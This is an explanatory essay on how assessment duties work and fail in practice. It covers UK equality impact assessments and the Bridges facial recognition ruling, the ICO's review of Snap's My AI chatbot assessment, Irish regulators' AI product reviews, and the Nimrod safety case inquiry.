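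The Act does not specify how much regard is "due". The government suggests that officials changing a personal tax or benefit will probably need to assess all three needs in some depth, while those buying office equipment may only need to consider briefly how it would affect disabled people. The duty is procedural, so an authority may knowingly make a decision that leaves some group worse off, provided it first considers the effect properly and does not discriminate unlawfully. Legal scholars treat the duty as a textbook case of reflexive regulation.

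Anyone dissatisfied with a decision can seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge can quash the decision, so that the public body has to start again, or merely declare that it broke the law. The regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, can also assess a public body's compliance, give it 28 days to correct a failure, and ask for a court order if it does not.

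### Why officials fill in forms that the Act does not require

Public bodies usually meet the duty by completing an equality impact assessment, a document recording how a proposal would affect each protected group. The Act does not require one, and Meers notes that judges have repeatedly said so. The assessments became standard because an authority facing judicial review has to show that the right person thought about equality at the right time, which is hard to prove without a written record.

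The leading principles come from *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a 2008 challenge to post office closures under the earlier disability duty. Lord Justice Aikens held that decision-makers must know about the duty and fulfil it before and at the time they consider a policy. They must exercise it "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", not by ticking boxes. They cannot delegate it, and it continues after the decision. Aikens added that it is good practice to keep records, and that officials need not mention the duty expressly, but doing so "reduces the scope for argument". A document that names the duty is therefore easier to defend, even though ticking boxes does not fulfil the duty.

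The Court of Appeal built on these principles in *Bracking* (2013). The government had decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped disabled people live independently, and to pass the money to local authorities. According to the Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the court thought the consultation adequate but found a breach of the duty, because officials had not alerted the minister to the possible harm to disabled people or to her legal duties. The government later decided again to close the fund, and it closed in 2015.

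According to a summary by Garden Court Chambers, the judges in *Bracking* described a record of the steps taken to meet the duty as important evidence of compliance. The minister had to assess the risk of harm personally and before adopting the policy, since an assessment written afterwards would be a "rearguard action". General concern for equality was not enough; the statutory criteria needed specific attention. Officials had to enquire and report rigorously, and could not simply tell a minister what she wanted to hear.

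Each of these principles is meant to prevent a kind of pretence, but an official can turn each into part of a form. A dated document shows that the assessment came before the decision. A copy in the minister's papers shows that she saw it, a heading for each statutory need shows specific attention, and a box for a review date shows that the duty continues. Meers cites Sandra Fredman for the general point that the more firmly the courts settle what the duty involves, the easier the principles are to tick off.

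Official guidance encourages record-keeping while warning against the paperwork that results. The government says that there is no prescribed process and that an existing email or minute may be a sufficient record. It also says that written records from the time of the decision are the easiest way to demonstrate compliance, and that officials should note when a decision has no effect on equality. A one-line note is a sensible precaution for a single decision, but a large council makes so many decisions that these notes add up to a lot of paperwork.

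A public body can complete an assessment form and still lose in court. Thornton and Smith, in *Complying with duties under the Equality Act 2010*, describe how South Ayrshire Council in Scotland decided to close a day centre for adults with complex needs. The council's business plan had scheduled a consultation and an equality impact assessment for the spring of 2019, but the responsible board appears to have decided on closure on 26 June before either was done. The judge, Lord Boyd, found that a later scoping exercise had "all the hallmarks of a tick-box exercise completed after the decision ...", and he set the closure aside.

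Judges do not always require public bodies to investigate further. The government's guidance gives the example of a council that closed a library after comparing the ethnicity of its users with that of other library users and of the local population. The comparison showed that the share of Asian users differed, and the council weighed this before going ahead. A court rejected the claim that the council should have investigated further.

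### The 2013 review and the case for a statutory code

By 2012 ministers suspected that public bodies were doing far more than the duty required. The Home Secretary announced a review that May, as part of a campaign against red tape, and appointed a steering group led by Rob Hayward, a former Conservative MP. The group held round tables, visited public bodies, invited written evidence and drew on qualitative research before reporting in September 2013.

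The group found "gold-plating", the British term for over-compliance. *Public Sector Equality Duty Review* (Miller, 2013), the ministerial statement responding to the group's report, singled out procurement, where public bodies impose requirements on the firms and charities that bid for their contracts. The group advised public bodies to comply proportionately, collect diversity data only where necessary, and remove barriers to small bidders. It asked the equality commission to clarify the minimum legal requirements and the government to look for quicker and cheaper ways to settle disputes than judicial review. The group thought it was too early to judge the duty's impact and proposed a full evaluation in 2016. Its members could not agree on the more specific rules that support the duty in England, which require many authorities to publish equality objectives and yearly information.

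Onora O'Neill, who then chaired the commission, objected that the group had drawn firmer conclusions than its "fairly light evidence" justified. The foreword claimed, for example, that no public body had tried to reduce its compliance costs. She saw no evidence for this in the review, and it did not match the commission's experience, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog calls for statutory code for public sector equality duty*. She was also disappointed that the group had not fully considered the commission's existing guidance.

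The steering group also reported "little hard evidence" that the duty had improved policies or services, and much of the evidence it received came from equality professionals and other supporters. Kate Clayton-Hathway, a researcher at Oxford Brookes University, accepted that there was a gap in the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Need for ‘Hard Evidence’ of Public Sector Equality Duty Outcomes* (2013). She thought it understandable so soon after the duty began, when authorities were still setting up consultations and collecting baseline data. She also complained that the group had treated equality requirements in procurement purely as a burden and overlooked firms that had gained from them. The group could not tell how much of the paperwork was useless, because nobody had compared the assessments with the decisions that followed.

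O'Neill also wanted to cut bureaucracy, but through a statutory code, which courts must take into account. She argued that courts give a code far more weight than guidance, so a public body that had followed one could rely on it when challenged. With guidance alone, a cautious body does extra to be safe. This fits Calfee and Craswell's model, in which a firm that knows exactly what the law requires has no reason to do more.

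A code would probably have helped most with formal questions, such as whether a short minute is an adequate record of a minor decision. A council would still have had to work out how closing a particular care home would affect the residents. Officials might also have treated the code as a more authoritative checklist. The government's December 2023 guidance advises authorities not to gold-plate their compliance, but it is non-statutory, so a public body cannot rely on it in court with the confidence that O'Neill wanted a code to give.

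### Facial recognition in Cardiff

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal had to decide, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, what the duty requires when a public body uses software it has not tested. The case concerned AFR Locate, a live facial recognition system that South Wales Police used at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019.

Officers mounted cameras on police vehicles, poles or posts. Software called NeoFace Watch found the faces in the live footage, measured their features and compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. It gave each comparison a similarity score and issued an alert if the score passed a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but misses more of the people the police want. After an alert, an officer compared the two images and decided whether to act. The system deleted unmatched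 faces immediately. It may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, and the overwhelming majority belonged to people of no interest to the police.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had filmed him twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. On the shopping street, the system produced ten possible matches in eight hours, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. With support from the campaign group Liberty, Bridges argued that the police had breached his right to private life, data protection law and the equality duty. The High Court rejected all his claims in 2019.

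The police had completed an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before the trial began. It identified no concerns, and they never wrote another. Bridges's lawyers at first complained that it dealt only with direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of their race or sex. It did not address whether the software might discriminate indirectly by misidentifying women or people from ethnic minorities more often. At the appeal hearing, however, his barrister told the judges that his real complaint was that the police were still failing to find out whether it did. The equality claim therefore depended on what the police knew about the software, and very little on the quality of the written assessment.

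The High Court had found "an air of unreality" in this claim because there was no firm evidence that this particular software was biased. The appeal judges thought this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists so that an authority does not inadvertently overlook something it ought to take into account. The duty does not require the impossible, but the police had to take reasonable steps to discover effects they did not yet know about.

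The police relied partly on their "human failsafe", the rule that nobody would be stopped unless an officer agreed with the match. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. More fundamentally, a safeguard against acting on a bad match does not show whether the software produces more bad matches for some groups than for others.

They also relied on a review of 290 alerts by one of their own officers, Dominic Edgell. Of these, 208 were false, including 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. Many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose generic features the software often matched to other faces. About 98.5% of the false alerts were for people the police classed as "white north European". Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

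Those figures could not support his conclusion, because he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. His percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white people and three for everyone else. The table shows what these counts would mean for three invented crowds of 100,000 people.

| People in the crowd who are not white | False alerts per 10,000 white people | False alerts per 10,000 other people |
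|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.6 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 20.8 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 22.8 | 3 |

The same alerts could come from software that misidentifies people who are not white about three times as often as white people, equally often, or far less often. Three alerts are also too few to support much of a conclusion. The police pointed out that they could not know the make-up of the crowd, because the system deleted unmatched faces to protect privacy. The judges accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing. They also noted that Edgell was not a technical expert.

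Finally, the police had a statement from Paul Roberts, who worked for the software's supplier. He said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without examining the data. He said that facial recognition systems are commonly biased, but he could not say that this one was.

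The court did not decide which of the two experts was right. It held that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. They had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit. The supplier's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty to it. The judges also rejected the idea that the duty is lighter during a trial of the technology. If anything, they said, gathering information matters more then. They hoped that any police force planning to use the technology would do everything it reasonably could to make sure the software was not biased.

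The police lacked a fact about the software, so they would have lost even with a longer form. The judges did not say how the police should have obtained this fact. One obvious way would be to run the software on photographs of people whose race and sex the testers already know, which avoids the problem of the deleted faces.

The case also involved a data protection impact assessment, a separate document that the police had to write about the risks of using people's personal data. This assessment failed for a very different reason. The police had explained how the system worked, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive, and argued that they were respecting the right to private life. The court held that they were not, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the assessment had not properly addressed the risks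 to people's rights. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had also criticised the document for ignoring racial and gender bias, but the judges held that this was outside the ground of appeal. Even a diligent author could have failed, because the assessment depended on a legal question that the High Court had answered in the police's favour.

Bridges won on three of his five grounds. He lost on proportionality because the court thought the effect on him was minor compared with the potential benefits of the system. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence of actual bias, and that the police did not intend to appeal. Both sides agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required. A declaration is a mild penalty compared with the loss of a railway's approval. It gives police forces little reason to pad their assessments. It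 also gives them little reason to pay for an expensive test, unless they fear the publicity or a harsher order next time.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, describe the court's approach as arguably stricter than usual. Public bodies can normally decide how far to investigate, and judges intervene only if the choice is unreasonable. Here the judges asked whether the police had done all they reasonably could, and looked closely at the statistics and the expertise of the person who compiled them. Maxwell and Tomlinson leave open how the duty would apply to a new kind of algorithm with no record of bias, but think the court's reasoning favours the strict approach.

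They also place the case in a wider trend of courts requiring governments, rather than the people affected, to do the testing. In *Ewert v Canada*, an Indigenous prisoner challenged psychological tools for predicting reoffending that researchers had developed and validated mostly on non-Indigenous people. He could not show that the tools were inaccurate for people like him, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the government because the concerns were credible and long-standing and the government could easily have done the research. The Canadian statute required "all reasonable steps" to ensure accuracy, which is a more explicit demand than "due regard".

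### What civil servants expect from a similar duty

Few equality assessments receive the scrutiny that the Cardiff cameras did. One civil servant in Meers's study said they are "very rarely challenged or monitored". Meers recruited participants through Prolific, a commercial online panel, screening 2,152 public sector workers to find 990 whose jobs involved policy. The 267 who completed the written survey took 22 minutes on average.

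Many participants described assessments that came too late. A senior policy manager said that officials complete them before the final decision, but often after settling the policy with outside groups, when changes are hard to make. Others reported copying text from old forms, or using a spreadsheet that allowed only "yes" or "no" where neither was accurate. Meers interprets this as a sign of widespread non-compliance with the principles in *Bracking*, even where an assessment exists. Some participants had also seen assessments improve a service, particularly where senior managers took them seriously. The participants chose to take part and were relying on memory, so their accounts can illustrate how assessments go wrong but can't establish how common these problems are.

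The experiment with 432 civil servants concerned the socio-economic duty in section 1 of the Equality Act, which the government plans to bring into force in England. This duty is weaker than the one in section 149 because it covers only strategic decisions and requires due regard to the "desirability" of reducing inequality. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated it on two scales from 1 to 5. A higher tick-box score means stronger agreement that the duty would be a tick-box exercise.

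| Version of the policy | Mean tick-box score | Mean effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| No new money, guidance only | 4.31 | 1.75 |
| No new money, enforcement powers | 3.88 | 2.02 |
| £20 million, guidance only | 4.01 | 2.15 |
| £20 million, enforcement powers | 3.74 | 2.18 |

New money and enforcement each had statistically significant effects on both the effectiveness score and the tick-box score. Meers had predicted that money would matter more for both, and says the results support this, but they do so only for effectiveness. Enforcement did more to lower the expectation of box-ticking. Alone, it cut the tick-box score by 0.43 points, while new money alone cut it by 0.30.

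Meers calls the effects large. The share of participants who thought the duty would be "not at all effective" was 38% in the version with neither money nor enforcement and 18% in the version with both. But the published test statistics imply that enforcement explains only about 3% of the variation in tick-box scores, and money about 1%. Even with both, the average participant leaned towards expecting a tick-box exercise, and only 20% disagreed that it would be one. The study also measured only expectations, so it can't show whether enforcement would improve the thinking in an assessment or just the record of it.

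In their written answers, some civil servants who wanted enforcement called for independent audits, or for someone to check whether a policy had its predicted effects. Others valued a legal "stick" mainly because their senior managers listen when staff can tell them that the law requires something. None of them mentioned judicial review or the courts.

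## Snap's data protection assessment of its AI chatbot

South Wales Police wrote the data protection assessment for their cameras under a British rule that copies Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 35 binds companies as well as public bodies, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. In 2023 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used it against the American company Snap over My AI, a chatbot that Snap had added to its messaging app, Snapchat.

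### What Article 35 requires

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, requires controllers to assess, before they start, any use of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. New technology makes a high risk more likely. The ICO interprets "rights and freedoms" as everything the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so controllers must consider more than privacy.

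The British text, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, sets out the minimum contents of an assessment. The controller must describe what it will do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the measures it will take against those risks. The list does not specify how deep the analysis must go.

Article 36 also requires companies to consult the regulator before starting if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this could cover any project that needs safeguards. In Snap's case, the ICO applied it to the risk that remains after safeguards. A company must therefore consult the regulator before launch if it rates the remaining risk as "high", but not if it rates it as "medium". The company chooses the rating itself, so it has an incentive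 to choose "medium".

### A launch and five assessments

Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). According to the decision, Snap began considering a chatbot in January 2023. It built My AI on an OpenAI language model and released it to paying subscribers on 27 February. On 19 April it made the chatbot available to everyone in the UK. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users there, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). While only subscribers had access, more than a third of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

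When someone sent My AI a question, Snap passed it to OpenAI along with some of that person's earlier messages, their city, and whether they were under 18. If the question suggested an interest in buying something, Snap also shared it with Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement for the reply. A teenager who treated My AI as a friend might tell it about an illness or their sexuality, and the law gives extra protection to information about both.

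Snap dated the first version of its assessment 24 February, three days before the launch, and the second 13 April, six days before the general release. The ICO met Snap on 20 April and later asked informally for the assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. On 19 May the ICO formally demanded every version. Snap's third version has the same date, and its fourth came a week later. By 5 June the ICO had unredacted copies of all four.

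On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out a proposed order and invites a reply. The order would have stopped Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. Snap sent a fifth version of the assessment on 22 November.

### What the regulator found missing

The early versions of the assessment listed risks in a table and rated them in single words, such as "probable" or "significant", without giving reasons. The ICO provisionally found gaps under all four legal headings.

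| Required content | Gaps in the early versions | What the fifth version added |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How Snap used conversations for advertising, how long it kept each kind of data, how many people used My AI | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft each did, with retention periods and user numbers |
| Necessity and proportionality | How a generative chatbot differs from a search box | A discussion of whether people would tell a chatbot more than a search engine |
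| Risks | Advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale, teenagers' understanding of the technology | Seven general risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate assessment against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code |
| Measures | Any protection specific to teenagers (first two versions), an explanation of policies that supposedly all but removed one risk | The expected effect of each measure, and alternatives that Snap had rejected |

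The first three versions of the assessment relied on a notice, shown when people first opened My AI, that told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap then removed this warning from the notice and left it on a support page. The fourth version recorded the change but did not explain it, although the ICO had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information with the chatbot.

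All four early versions of the assessment rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as accepted, which should have led Snap to consult the regulator under Article 36. Snap said the rating was a mistake. In a signed statement, a senior executive said that meetings held between 22 and 24 February had settled on "medium", that the first assessment recorded this wrongly, and that nobody noticed as the error passed into later versions. The ICO noted some inconsistency between this account and Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and dropped the Article 36 charge.

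If the explanation is right, Snap's formal record overstated the danger to children for months and nobody who used the document corrected it. That makes it hard to believe that the assessment guided the launch. Snap did say that its detailed privacy and risk reviews were in separate internal documents, so its staff may have thought about the risks properly and summarised them badly. In that case, Snap made its decision separately from the document that the law requires.

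### Why the fifth version passed

The ICO accepted the fifth version because its description and analysis went into "significantly greater depth". It cited the High Court's first ruling in the Cardiff facial recognition case for the legal test. Under that test, which leaves a company a lot of room to be wrong, a controller has to use reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry, and fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking.

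Snap used some of that leeway when it concluded that people would "if anything" be "more tentative" with My AI than with an ordinary search service. The ICO counted this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but it expressly declined to say whether Snap's answer was reasonable. It also made no finding on whether Snap kept data for too long or had a lawful basis for using it.

Snap also lowered its risk ratings for teenagers after accounting for safeguards. It rated the risk of My AI showing them unsuitable content "high" before safeguards and "medium" after, and the risk that they would not understand what happened to their data "high" before and "low" after. None of the remaining risks was high, so Snap still had no duty to consult the ICO. The decision sets out Snap's reasons for these reductions, but it reports no test by the ICO of what My AI told a 14-year-old. The Court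 of Appeal had faulted the Cardiff police for failing to test their software, though under the equality duty.

### What changed in the product

Two changes clearly came after the preliminary notice. In December 2023 Snap revised the message people see when they first open My AI, and it appears to have restored the warning about sensitive information. By February 2024 Snap had told the ICO that parents could switch the chatbot on or off on a teenager's account. For the period before that, the decision mentions only that parents could see whether their child was using it.

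Other safeguards in the fifth version are harder to attribute to the rewriting. Snap told OpenAI whether a user was a teenager so that the chatbot would answer suitably, but in July 2023, before the notice, Snap had already described sharing the user's age group. The decision doesn't say when My AI began refusing to write school essays. It also records no reduction in the data that Snap collected and no end to the advertising. Between the fourth and fifth versions, My AI began accepting voice messages, which gave Snap a new kind of personal data to handle.

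The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an order or a fine. It found that Snap complied with Article 35 "as of 22 November 2023". It called the earlier risk assessments cursory but made no final ruling on whether the launch had broken the law. Article 35 requires the assessment before the processing, but Snap's compliant assessment came almost nine months after people began using the chatbot. The judges in *Bracking* had dismissed that kind of late assessment as a rearguard action.

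A company that studies the outcome could reasonably conclude that a thin assessment carries little risk. The company saves the work if the regulator never asks for the assessment, and can otherwise do it when asked, with the product already on sale. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the penalty for falling short was small, so Article 35 gave Snap little reason either to pad its first assessment or to do it well.

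One reply is that the law worked as intended, because Article 35 exists to make companies look for risks and add protections, and Snap ended up doing both. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, cautioned against dismissing the outcome as "nothing to see here". Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO’s Snap decision on genAI enforcement* describes the ICO as working collaboratively with Snap to reduce the risks. The ICO's Stephen Almond called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" in its closing statement (ICO (2024)), and the ICO promised to keep monitoring My AI.

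This reply is stronger on the safeguards than on the analysis. Parents can use an off switch however good or bad the assessment is, and the threat of an order that would have shut down the chatbot in Britain was significant. The fifth version of the assessment was fuller than the first, and its list of rejected alternatives gives a regulator specific choices to challenge, but nobody outside Snap checked whether its predictions were any better.

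### Assessments by other AI developers

Evidence from a larger group of companies comes from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviews their AI products before release, usually by voluntary arrangement. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work, which covered about 180 products and services between 2021 and 2025. William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026) reports that 59% of the products launched in 2024 and 2025 received recommendations, typically three, and that one review produced 18. It also reports that about 95% of all the products launched without a delay caused by the regulator, which delayed or stopped nine.

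The most common faults in the documents resemble Snap's. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) mentions high-level statements of compliance without evidence or reasoning, which led to long exchanges and sometimes delayed launches. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) reports that such an assessment may lead the regulator to ask for a pause. Neither summary gives the number of poor assessments. The 59% is not a failure rate for assessments, because the recommendations concerned products as well as paperwork and the regulator was describing the results of its own scheme.

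Some of the reviews did change how companies used data. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train a language model on its users' personal data. The Irish regulator found the notices confusing and the objection form hard to use, and Meta agreed to pause. In February 2025 Meta presented a revised assessment, more filtering and stronger measures to remove identifying details, and the regulator saw no grounds for further action. Another company had planned to train on every public post since its platform began, but agreed to leave out everything from before 2014. In both cases the regulator stepped in before the training, when the company could still leave data out.

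Since 2023 the Irish regulator has also asked developers of language models to recheck their assessments against what happens after release. It does some of this checking itself, and in January 2025 its staff were monitoring a live chatbot when they found that people using it on a phone without a subscription could not refuse to have their data used for training. About 7.7 million people may have been affected. The company fixed the fault by February and promised not to train on data it had collected in the meantime. Even a close reading of the company's assessment might not have revealed the fault.

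Formal enforcement has been much slower. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Article 35 required Google to carry out an assessment before it used personal data to develop PaLM 2, a language model. If it did, Article 35 could also apply to other developers when they build a model, long before they release a product like My AI. It would cover only the use of personal data, whereas the EU AI Act separately requires evaluations of the most capable models. Two years later the inquiry was still open, though Mediafax's *Gigantul Google, taxat în UE cu sute de milioane de euro* reported that it had reached an advanced stage.

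Ireland's Data Protection Commission can move faster when it does not need to rule on an assessment. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court after X, formerly Twitter, refused to stop training its Grok model on users' data. X then undertook to stop and to delete the datasets. The commission opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

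In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry into X, this time with Article 35 in its stated scope. The inquiry followed media reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Investigators can compare any assessment X made with the images, whereas Snap's regulator had only forecasts to review.

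## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

Few of the judges and regulators described so far compared an assessment with what happened afterwards. An official British inquiry did so after RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. It cost several hundred thousand pounds and listed the hazard that destroyed XV230.

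### Why engineers argue for safety

Until 1974, British safety law consisted largely of separate rules for each industry, which officials wrote after accidents to require particular precautions. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide for people who write safety cases for British military aircraft, explains that the rules could not keep up with new technology. The 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act instead set goals and let employers work out how to meet them. Safety cases, which nuclear sites had needed since 1965, then spread to other dangerous industries. They became compulsory offshore too after explosions and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

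An inspector using a checklist can confirm that a required valve is there, but may miss a danger that no rule-writer thought of. A safety case requires the operator, who should know the system best, to look for dangers and argue that it has controlled them.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, gives the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The engineers define each of those terms, then list three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection caused by the pump. To show that they have controlled each hazard, they break the claim into smaller claims until evidence such as a test result can support each one directly. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, stresses that a safety case needs both evidence and an argument that explains how the evidence supports the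 claim.

In Britain, "safe" usually means that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that an operator may stop reducing a risk when the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This standard is also vague, but it is not purely procedural, because an operator is not supposed to run a system whose risks it could reasonably reduce.

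### The fire

The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet, an early jet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in 1969. The aircraft's manufacturers introduced the fatal weakness in three stages. Around 1969 they fitted a duct that carried hot air through the lower fuselage. They extended the system about ten years later to supply extra air conditioning, and in about 1989 they added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. After that, fuel could reach pipes at about 400 degrees, in a compartment the crew could not get to.

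XV230 had just refuelled in the air when the fire began. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in next to the duct. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling. If the fuel did overflow, probably no part of the aircraft had failed, so a mechanic would have found nothing to repair. The safety case was meant to identify dangers like this in the design itself.

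### How an open hazard became a tolerable one

The executive summary of the review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet carried out the third, which ended in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

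BAE's engineers were supposed to list the hazards, rate the risk from each and show what controlled it. They left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". Many of these entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision, and its team did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work, although no one at QinetiQ had read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art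 of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several places where the safety case did not match the aircraft.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
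| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

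The last estimate was far too optimistic. If it covered all the couplings on an aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The ground crews who repaired the leaks could have corrected the estimate, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write the safety case. Very few people there knew it existed, and the complete version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

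In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a specialist's summary of the review, nobody considered what this meant for the safety case.

### Haddon-Cave's diagnosis

Haddon-Cave thought the main problem was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but the aircraft had changed since 1969, was getting older and had begun to fly more demanding missions. Staff who assumed it was safe treated the safety case as "archaeology", searching old design documents for confirmation instead of examining the aircraft afresh. Braithwaite and colleagues had used the term "ritualism" for a similar loss of purpose in nursing homes.

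Outsourcing made this worse. The ministry paid BAE to do the analysis but was too inattentive to question it, and perhaps lacked the expertise. In the review's words, the ministry's team "outsourced its thinking". Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the aircraft produced huge documents, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". The documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether staff had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

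The law may also encourage paperwork. One reason the Ministry of Defence gives in its guidance for having a written safety case is that common law puts more weight on written evidence than on verbal testimony. British officials fill in equality assessments for much the same reason. But the Nimrod paperwork did not protect those who produced it, since the review named and criticised ten people.

The review also blamed years of reorganisation and budget cuts. From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and its managers paid less attention to whether aircraft were safe to fly. This makes it hard to say how much of the failure came from the use of safety cases, because a tired and distracted team might have handled a checklist just as badly.

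### The remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he later called "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write their own and give the people who fly and maintain aircraft a major role. Each case should be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, and staff should keep it up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

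UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the government's main response, which was to create a new military aviation authority. The authority is separate from the parts of the ministry that operate aircraft, and it makes a named senior officer responsible for each aircraft's safety case once the aircraft is in service. The manual does not include a template because people might fill it in without much critical analysis. But the ministry rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the official definition still calls for a case that the system "is safe".

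Years after the review, and despite the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority still found that safety cases were "all too often" collections of evidence with no coherent argument. By then, a second Nimrod safety case had cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, though the higher cost does not mean it was worse. Outside the armed forces, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation added the review's list of shortcomings to its guidance for inspectors.

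### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is part of the problem, and three of her criticisms fit the Nimrod. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson has suggested that this confirmation bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the case when they should be challenging it. She also criticises safety cases that engineers write after finishing the design, when changes are expensive, and those they treat as paperwork.

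In a paper on objections to safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, call the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end. Hobbs takes a more pessimistic view. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports research which found that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

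Hawkins thinks better practice can deal with the problem. In his method, engineers stop after each step of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong, and independent reviewers later examine the whole case. Anyone who looked for contrary evidence in the Nimrod case would have found maintenance records that contradicted the estimate of one leak in a million hours. Hawkins illustrates the method with the insulin pump but does not test whether teams that use it miss fewer hazards.

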